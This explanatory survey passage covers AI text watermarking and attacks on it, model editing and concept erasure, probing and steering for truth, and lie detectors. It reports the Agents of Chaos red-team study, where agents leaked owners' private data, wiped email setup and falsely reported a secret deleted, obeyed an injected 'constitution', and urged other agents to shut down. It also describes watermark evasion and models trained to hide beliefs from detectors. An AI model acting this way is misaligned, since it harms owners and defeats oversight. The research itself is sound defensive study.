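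Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tested whether rewriting could defeat watermark detection, using rewriting models much weaker than today's. Most of the team was at the University of Maryland, including Soheil Feizi, who had worked on certified defences against adversarial patches. They watermarked passages of about 300 tokens and set the detector to flag 1% of human texts. It detected 99.8% of the unaltered passages. After one rewrite it detected 80.7% or 54.6%, depending on the rewriting model, and after five successive rewrites it detected less than 20%. For passages of 50 or 100 tokens, repeated rewriting left the detector no better than guessing. Human raters judged that about 70% of the rewrites by one of the models kept the original content well, so the attack loses some content, but a spammer could easily accept that.

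The same team also forged the watermark. They queried a watermarked model a million times, recorded which words tended to follow each of 181 common words, and used the counts to guess the green lists. A tool then suggested green words to a person writing by hand. The forged texts nearly always scored higher than genuine watermarked ones. Someone could use this to make an offensive text look like the output of a particular company's model.

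Kirchenbauer and colleagues had anticipated this kind of attack. They suggested using a secret key and making each list depend on several previous tokens instead of one, which gives an attacker far more lists to learn. But if each list depends on the last five tokens, changing one token scrambles the lists for the next five, which makes the watermark easier to remove. They recommended two or three tokens as a compromise.

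Instead of using watermarks, some detectors store everything a model writes and search it for similar text. Sadasivan and colleagues showed how a malicious teacher could use such a detector to frame a student. The teacher asks the model to paraphrase the student's essay, the company stores the paraphrase, and the detector then matches the original essay to the paraphrase. The attack worked every time. These detectors also require companies to keep their users' conversations.

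### Whether any detector can work

Sadasivan and colleagues went on to prove a limit on all detectors. They measured a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing, which is the largest possible gap between the probabilities that the two assign to the same set of texts. For any detector,

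AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof starts from the fact that the texts a detector flags form a set, so the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Adding up the best case over every threshold gives the formula. If TV is 0.2, no detector can do better than 0.68. To catch 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, TV has to be at least 0.89. The team argued that better models would write more like people, so TV would shrink and detection would get harder. They supported this with a toy language and estimates for GPT-2 models of increasing size.

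A few weeks later, another Maryland group, including Chakraborty, Bedi and Furong Huang, replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, the distance between collections of human and machine posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. The number needed for detection is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between single human and machine posts, so halving TV takes four times as many posts.

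Suppose that people use a certain turn of phrase in 50% of their sentences, a model uses it in 60%, and their writing is otherwise identical. For one sentence, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1 and the upper limit on a detector's AUROC is 0.595, barely better than guessing. In 100 independent sentences, people use the phrase about 50 times and the model about 60, each with a standard deviation of about 5. The TV between the two distributions of counts is about 0.68, which raises the limit to about 0.95.

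Both results hold. The first limit applies to whatever the detector examines, whether a sentence or a thousand posts, and the reply shows that the distance is larger for the thousand posts. The two groups disagree about how much text a detector will have in practice. A bot account supplies plenty, but a teacher may have only one essay, and its sentences are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a version of their result for dependent sentences, which requires a larger sample. In their experiments, giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Paraphrasing lowered scores by about 15%, though longer texts still helped.

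The reply also assumes that all the samples come from one source and that the detector knows how likely each text is to occur in human and in machine writing. Nobody knows those probabilities for human writing. A watermark partly solves the problem by increasing the distance between the two kinds of writing. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that their limit can be close to 1 for watermarked text, but they object that paraphrasing shrinks the distance again.

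### Weighing each token

People who don't have a watermark's key can match its pattern only by chance, so a detector can also calculate exactly how often unmarked text should match it. At Penn, Xiang Li, Weijie Su and colleagues used this in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) to work out the best way to score a text.

One of the watermarks they studied came from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI. It gives every candidate token a secret random number r between 0 and 1, calculated from the key and the preceding words, and picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's normal probability. Averaged over keys, each token still appears as often as it would without a watermark, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r. The average r is 0.5 in unmarked text and 1/(1 + p) in marked text. That is 0.67 for a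 token with a probability of 0.5 but only 0.503 for one with a probability of 0.99, so tokens the model was almost certain to write provide almost no evidence of the watermark.

An ideal detector would therefore give more weight to tokens where the model had several likely options. It can't do this directly, because the token probabilities depend on the prompt, which the detector doesn't have. The Penn group instead assumed only that the model never gives any token more than a certain probability. They then looked for the scoring rule that makes missed detections fall fastest in the worst case as the text gets longer, with false alarms held at a chosen rate. In their experiments, the resulting rules did as well as earlier ones and sometimes better.

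### Detectors without a key

Most commercial detectors look for patterns of style because their makers don't have the AI companies' watermark keys. RAID, a 2024 benchmark from Liam Dugan, Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues at Penn and other universities, tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts, covering 11 text generators, eight kinds of writing and 11 ways of disguising the text. At their default settings, several open detectors flagged a dangerously high share of human writing. To compare the detectors fairly, the team adjusted each one to flag 5% of human texts. Most caught much less machine-written text when that limit was lowered, and disguises or unfamiliar generators easily caused errors.

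Even a 5% false positive rate is high for classroom use. If a model wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 95% of those and flags 5% of the rest would flag 95 essays correctly and 45 wrongly, so about a third of the accused students would be innocent.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors, partly on RAID's texts, and applied the disguises to human writing as well as machine writing. Paraphrasing software, which people also use, made human writing look more like a machine's. Paraphrasing raised the AUROC of five detectors, but all nine caught fewer machine texts at a fixed threshold. AUROC averages over every threshold, so it can rise while a detector gets worse at the thresholds a school would use. Simple changes to characters were the most damaging disguises, and invisible characters cut one detector's catch rate to zero.

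### Watermarks in commercial chatbots

Google was the first large company to deploy a text watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) announced a version of the same method for Claude. Like Aaronson's, it changes only the source of the randomness and leaves the model's choices the same on average. Anthropic compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows where in pi the game started can check them.

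OpenAI followed on 5 October with textGrain, which came partly out of the Penn work. Li, a Penn postdoc, was its first author, and Su, now a researcher at OpenAI, was its corresponding author, according to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a report in China Science Daily. In some earlier watermarks, the key and the preceding words fully determine the next word, so repeating a question can produce the same answer. textGrain keeps part of the randomness and measures how much it uses.

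Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". textGrain might give "warm" a 70% chance with half of the possible keys and a 30% chance with the other half, so the average stays at 50%. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, and a 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits. The watermark therefore removes 0.12 bits, whereas a fixed choice would remove the whole bit. textGrain's designers set a limit on this loss, and a higher limit makes the watermark easier to detect.

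With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, textGrain's detection rate on psychology texts was about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. It was much lower in mathematics, where the model has fewer choices. In 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. This is probably partly because each changed word disturbs the words after it. For example, if the rule for each word depended on the four before it, changing a random quarter of the words would leave only 24% of the positions intact (0.75⁵).

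These figures look worse than Maryland's 98.4% at 200 tokens, which came with a far lower false alarm rate. But the Maryland test used a small 2022 model to continue news articles, a task with many plausible next words, and added a bias that changed which words the model chose. OpenAI wanted to watermark a much stronger model without making it worse, and its tests found no meaningful loss of performance. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

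Attackers have also improved. The United Nations University describes a 2025 attack that finds the words where the model had the most choice and rewrites only those. Watermarking methods that preserve text quality put most of their signal in these words, so the attack removes most of the watermark and keeps the meaning.

Even a genuine mark doesn't prove that the ideas came from a machine. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a person's own work can carry the mark after Claude translates or summarises it. A missing mark also proves little, since the text may be short or heavily edited, or come from a model without a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that watermarks could prevent misuse only if all the major models had them. Open-weight models make this hard, because the watermark is a step in the software that picks each token, and people who run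 a model themselves can leave it out.

### The European marking rules

Companies have adopted watermarks now largely because of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the EU market on or after that date. It has applied to older systems since 2 December 2026, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, gave them four more months (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

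A code of practice with about 190 signatories sets out how companies can meet the duty. It exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, discussed this threshold with major providers and said that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts. The exemption also makes statistical sense, because a detector has few tokens to count in a short text, but it means the code does not cover most social media posts and product reviews.

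Anthropic watermarks text from its supported models worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT and Codex text by default only in the EU but lets business customers elsewhere turn the watermark on, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic lets only groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools check a text, and OpenAI allows only approved researchers and specialist organisations. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. However, opening the detectors to the public would risk helping attackers evade them. When Sadasivan and colleagues let an attacker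 check several rewrites against the Maryland detector and keep the one with the lowest score, the detection rate fell from 99.8% to 4.0%.

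## Locating and editing facts inside a model

David Bau's lab at Northeastern studies where a neural network stores a piece of knowledge and whether researchers can change it without altering the rest of what the network has learned.

### Tracing a fact

A GPT model continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates which part of the network supplies that answer. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Every token has its own list of activations at every layer, so even a short sentence gives hundreds of places to look.

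Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal, and the program records every activation. In the second, it adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. The third run repeats the noisy one but puts back a single recorded list of activations, then lets the model finish. The effect of that list is

effect = P(Seattle | noise, one list restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

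If noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to almost nothing and restoring one list brings it back to 40%, that list carries much of the information needed to predict "Seattle".

The team did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring one list in a middle layer brought back 8.7 of those points when the list belonged to the last token of the subject's name (the end of "Needle"). Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward steps, which brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The team concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

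### Changing one entry

If that is right, changing one of those layers should change the fact. The team's editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a table of weights W in the layer as a lookup table. It takes in a key k, the activations that represent the subject, and returns a value v = Wk, which represents what the model knows about it. To store a new value under an old key, ROME computes

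W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The first bracket is the difference between the value we want and the value the table currently returns. C, which the team estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer normally receives.

Take the smallest case, where W and C are both the 2 by 2 identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The old table returns (1, 0) for k, so the gap is (−1, 1). The divisor is 1, and the change is [[−1, 0], [1, 0]], which gives

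W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The new table sends k to (0, 1), as intended, and still sends (0, 1) to itself. But it changes the output for a key that overlaps with k. The old table returned (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, and the new one turns it into (0, 1.4).

C limits this spillover. Suppose that k is (1, 1) and the layer's usual keys lie mostly along the first axis, so that C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. A stored key (1, 0) then receives 10% of the change, instead of the 50% it would receive if C were the identity matrix.

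To get k, the program averages the subject's activations over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. To get v, it uses gradient descent to find activations that make the model give the new answer without changing how the model categorizes the subject. After finding k and v, it changes the weights in one calculation.

A good edit has to survive rewording and leave other subjects alone. The team built a test set, CounterFact, from 21,919 false statements, such as one that makes the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine. An edit counts as a success if the model now gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. For related subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer has to stay ahead. These are results for 2,000 edits, made one at a time, to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

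| Method | Edited statement | Reworded statement | Related subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| The same, with a limit on the change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND, a second network trained to write edits | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. The scoring is lenient, since the new answer only has to become more likely than the old one, but the edits also changed the text the models generated. After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. This shows that the edit affected more than the targeted answer, and that the model will make up details to support a false fact. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. Edits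 also work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark.

The lab later applied ROME to Mamba, a different kind of language model, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024).

### Thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time, and running it repeatedly soon degrades the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts together. While ROME forces the table to return exactly the new value, MEMIT chooses the table that minimizes the total error over all the new facts and an estimate of the old ones, so no single fact can distort the weights too much. It also spreads each change over several layers (six in GPT-J), because smaller changes do less damage.

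After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9% of the edited statements and 88.6% of the reworded ones. The model was correct on 73.7% of related facts, down from 83.5% before the edits. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, no better than chance. MEMIT's edits took about seven and a half hours. MEMIT also worked on a 20-billion-parameter model, with slightly lower scores.

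Adding true information is the more useful task, and the team tested it more strictly, requiring the right answer to be the model's top prediction. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J got 96.7% of the facts right, up from 26.4%.

These scores mostly measure the facts themselves. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024), a Berkeley study, also tested whether the edited model could still do ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The researchers made up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. At first the damage was gradual: the model lost some earlier edits, related facts changed, and task scores fell slightly. Then a single edit made the model forget nearly all its earlier edits, fail at the tasks and stop accepting new edits. This happened after as few as 100 edits in some runs and near 1,000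 in others. These edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones, so a program could probably catch them by size, but that wouldn't prevent the gradual decline. Editing with MEMIT led to the same two stages. Both models are small and old by now, and the study tested the editing methods of its time.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME edits a layer chosen from tracing results averaged over many facts, and the success of its edits seemed to confirm that tracing locates facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they traced where the fact seemed to be and then tried editing it at different layers. If tracing finds the right place, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is strongest.

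Tracing results did not predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked at nearly every layer tested, including for facts that tracing placed elsewhere. Results were nearly the same for erasing or strengthening a fact, which should depend more on where the fact is, and tracing never explained more than about 3% of the variation.

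Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. This fits a conjecture in the ROME paper that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. It still weakens the original argument, because a successful edit is then poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Tracing is still somewhat useful for finding which token matters, since ROME works better at the end of the subject's name than elsewhere.

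The difference between overriding a fact and erasing it matters for safety, because an edit that only overrides dangerous knowledge may leave the original in the weights, where an attacker could recover it.

### Vectors for tasks, circuits for behaviour

The lab has since used the same method of restoring one piece at a time to study things other than facts. Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, up:", a model will usually write "down", having picked up the task from the examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), Eric Todd, Bau and colleagues scrambled the answers in such prompts and then restored the output of one attention head at a time. (Each layer's attention consists of many heads working in parallel.) A small number of heads brought back the right answers. The team added together the average outputs of those heads to get a list of numbers called the function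 vector. When they added this vector to the activations for a lone word with no examples, the model often performed the task.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, breaks a model's activations into smaller parts called features, many of which a person can label, and estimates how much each one contributes to an answer. The strongest features and the links between them form the circuit. In one test, a classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier had largely learned gender. People read the features in the circuit and removed those about gender. The classifier then relied much more on profession, although nobody had collected balanced data. This edit is closer to what a safety engineer would want than changing a fact about a landmark, because it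 removes a bad reason for an answer and keeps the good one.

### Erasing concepts

An image generator of the diffusion type starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts what to take away. The gap between its prediction with a prompt and without one shows which way the prompt pulls the picture. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Rohit Gandikota, Bau and colleagues trained a generator to move the opposite way:

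new prediction = e₀ − η(e_c − e₀)

where e₀ is the original model's prediction without a prompt, e_c its prediction for the unwanted concept, and η the strength. If one number is 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 for "Van Gogh", training with η = 1 aims for 0.3. The method needs only the concept's name and no new pictures, and the team used it on artists' styles and nudity.

Minh Pham, Niv Cohen, Chinmay Hegde and colleagues showed in 2023 that this erasure could be bypassed, because an artificial word, found by optimization, could make several "erased" models draw the concept again with their weights unchanged. The three then worked with Bau's lab on *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), which distinguishes models that have lost the ability to draw something from models that merely avoid drawing it when asked by name. The team also used tests that don't depend on the prompt's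 wording, such as giving the model part of a picture to complete. They found that resistance to hostile prompts was weak evidence that a model had lost a concept.

For language models, *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses the model's own estimate of whether a passage on a subject such as dangerous biology reads like the work of an expert or a novice, and trains the model to make the expert's text less likely. Scores on multiple-choice tests of the subject fell close to guessing, while other abilities mostly survived. The earlier results on tamper-resistant models are a reason for caution, since those models also scored near guessing until someone ran the test differently. Bau also co-authored *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025), which argues that removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that it won't produce similar output, because it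 can do so by combining the information that remains.

### Where safety research has used this

Causal tracing gave researchers a standard for testing claims about a part of a model, which is to change the part and see whether the output changes. A 2026 survey in Bau's *Publications* organises much of the field around this idea. Editing itself has contributed less. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a research tool and warned that people could also use it to plant misinformation. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) offers at least a partial defence. A ROME edit adds a pattern to the weights in which every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, and the paper shows how this pattern can help identify the edited layer.

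The lab's recent papers relate more closely to the failures described in earlier sections. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, and that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A monitor that reads the model's representation of harm could therefore catch attacks that get past refusals. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2026) explains how a model tracks what each character in a story knows, and *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2026) identifies a few attention heads that encode a filtering condition, such as "is a fruit", which researchers can transfer to a different list. A 2026 manuscript under review, *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, proposes an explanation for emergent misalignment,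 in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

### Agents of Chaos

Much of the lab also took part in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a purely behavioural study. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to break a handful of AI agents running in a live setting. The team built the agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, on two models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with email, Discord chat, files that served as memory, and free use of the command line. Each had an owner, but other people could message it too.

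The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and describe eleven cases. Few needed any technical skill:

- An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in its owner's email. Asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details.
- A researcher asked Ash to keep a password secret and then to delete the message containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email setup and reported the secret gone. The message was still on the provider's server.
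- Another changed his or her Discord name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed in the same channel, because the account number had not changed, but in a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its memory files and handed over administrative access.
- A researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" and keep a link to it in memory, then edited the document. Ash followed the new rules, tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server, and passed the link to another agent without being asked.

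In the last case, a prompt injection persists because the agent rereads the planted text in every session. In another, two agents told to respond to each other's messages kept going for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, but nobody had given them a reason to stop.

Some attacks failed. The agents refused to forge the sender of an email, and one rejected more than 14 attempts to gain privileges with fake system tags. When a researcher claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, two agents correctly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the Discord account that was supposedly stolen. One agent warned another, unprompted, that a researcher was making the same suspicious request to both of them.

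The researchers aimed to show that such failures happen and did not measure how often. They didn't run the same attacks on both models, so the results can't be used to rank them. The agents were also unusually exposed, because their tools were unrestricted and their software often broke. Checking account numbers instead of names would have stopped the impersonation on Discord, but not on services that lack a reliable identifier. Shapira and colleagues think prompt injection is a more fundamental problem that can't be fixed the way a bug can. The Berkeley training defences reduced it considerably, but this study did not test agents trained that way. It also leaves open who should be responsible for the damage when a stranger's request leads an agent to destroy its owner's email.

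## Reading and steering a model's internal state, and testing explanations

Unlike the Space Needle's location, some of what a model reads about changes as the text goes on. Bau joined a mostly Harvard team that asked whether a language model tracks such changes internally. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied the board game Othello because they could check anything they found inside the model against the real board.

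### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The team trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as "C4", and the model learned to predict the next one without being given the rules or told that a board existed. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The team also trained a copy on data that left out every game starting with one particular move of the four possible openings. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the result.

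The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

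That is good evidence that the activations encode the board state, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information. The list of moves determines the board state, so a flexible probe might compute part of it itself. A network can also carry information that has no effect on its output.

To test this, the team changed the activations. They picked a square, say E6 with a white disc on it, and adjusted the activations x until the probe read the disc as black:

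x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's error measured against the altered board and α is the size of each step. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board. If the model picks its moves from this internal board, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered one.

It did. Across 1,000 test positions, the model's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors after the team changed the activations, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. Errors included both illegal moves the model predicted and legal moves it missed. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with the change and 2.59 without it. The results on those boards are the most convincing, since the model could not have learned what to play on them from any game in its training data.

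Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the first probes had used the wrong labels. Othello-GPT marks each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Because the players take turns, a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a single weighted sum can't reliably distinguish black from white across turns. With "mine", "yours" and "empty" as labels, a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black and white.

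The new labels also made the intervention much simpler. Adding a fixed list of numbers, the direction for "mine", to the activations flipped a disc with 0.10 errors on average, matching the earlier search. This strengthens the causal evidence, because with a single addition the researchers' optimization is less likely to have created the effect.

The model's internal board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the model often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. It probably has shortcuts for a nearly full board, where most empty squares are legal moves. Flipping discs in the internal board still changed its late moves correctly, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models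 on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### Looking for truth without labels

Every square in Othello has a known state, so a probe for it is easy to check. Researchers would also like to probe for truth, since a model may contain information about the right answer and still give a wrong one, for example by repeating a popular misconception because people often do.

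Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a project led from Berkeley, looked for such information without telling their program any right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average for all "Yes" statements from the first and the average for all "No" statements from the second, so that the final word is no longer the most obvious difference. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give each statement a probability p of being true, by minimising

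[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could keep this term small by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

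Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose both options equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The team also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so this encouraging result comes from one model. The loss also doesn't identify which group of answers is the true one, and the team scored whichever labelling was more accurate.

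Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would behave so consistently. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can be just as consistent. One such property is whether the question has an odd number of words. A probe that scores the answers "yes" and "no" as 1 and 0 for odd questions, and as 0 and 1 for even ones, has a loss of exactly zero, even though its scores don't depend on which answer is true.

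The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the team also tested which probes training produces. They had a 70-billion-parameter model read film reviews and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt. With these words added, the probes classified the reviews no better than chance, and many CCS runs sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another test, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

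Real data won't contain "Banana" and "Shed", but it does contain many opinions. A probe that detects what a character in the text believes could look accurate for a long time, until the character is wrong. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's related 2023 argument that existing probes generalize poorly and are unlikely to measure what a model believes.

### Steering towards true answers

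In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, by then working with Patel, Viégas, Pfister and Wattenberg at Harvard, used labelled answers instead and went on to change the model's behaviour. The team used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a separate linear probe on the output of each attention head in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to tell true answers from false ones. Most probes did little better than guessing, but the best was 83.3% accurate.

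They then picked the 48 most accurate heads. While the model writes, the software adds the same shift to each chosen head's output at every token:

new output = output + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α is the strength of the shift. The team used an α of 15, which moved each head's output by 15 standard deviations. Because the shift is constant, a developer can build it into the weights, and it adds almost no computation.

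The benchmark's main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share that say something informative, because a model could otherwise score 100% by replying "I have no comment" to everything:

| Model | True | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, shifted | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, with example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% |
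| Alpaca, shifted | 66.6% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna, shifted | 88.6% | 74.0% |

Putting good answers in the prompt worked better than the shift on the basic model, and combining the two worked slightly better still (51.4%). Dividing the last column by the one before it shows that the shift also raised the share of Vicuna's answers that were uninformative, from about 7% to about 16%. The gains were much smaller when the model had to choose between given answers. Alpaca's accuracy on this task rose from 27.8% to 31.9%.

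Other tests support the claim that the direction is related to truth. On LLaMA, a shift along the team's direction raised the main score by about 12 points, compared with three points for the direction CCS found and less than one for a random direction. Without any new tuning, the shift along the team's direction also improved accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

Li and colleagues took the gap of about 40 points between the probe's accuracy and the model's own as a sign that the model contained information that its answers didn't reflect. But the probe had an easier task, because it only had to choose between "true" and "false" and would get half right by guessing. The researchers noted that TruthfulQA covers one narrow sense of truth, the avoidance of common misconceptions.

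As of 2026, probes of this kind still fail on types of falsehood that weren't in their training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B and got nearly perfect scores within each type of falsehood, but probes trained on factual statements missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. The directions for factual truth and sycophancy were closer together in base models than in chat models, so chat training seems to separate them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes and found that they differed most in their training data, which determines which irrelevant features a probe also learns.

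The hardest case for a lie detector is a model that has learned to hide what it believes. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 such models and checked their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. Four detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were merely told to lie, but every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on the trained models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, at 82%, partly because the study had picked beliefs that appeared in it.

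### Explanations for people

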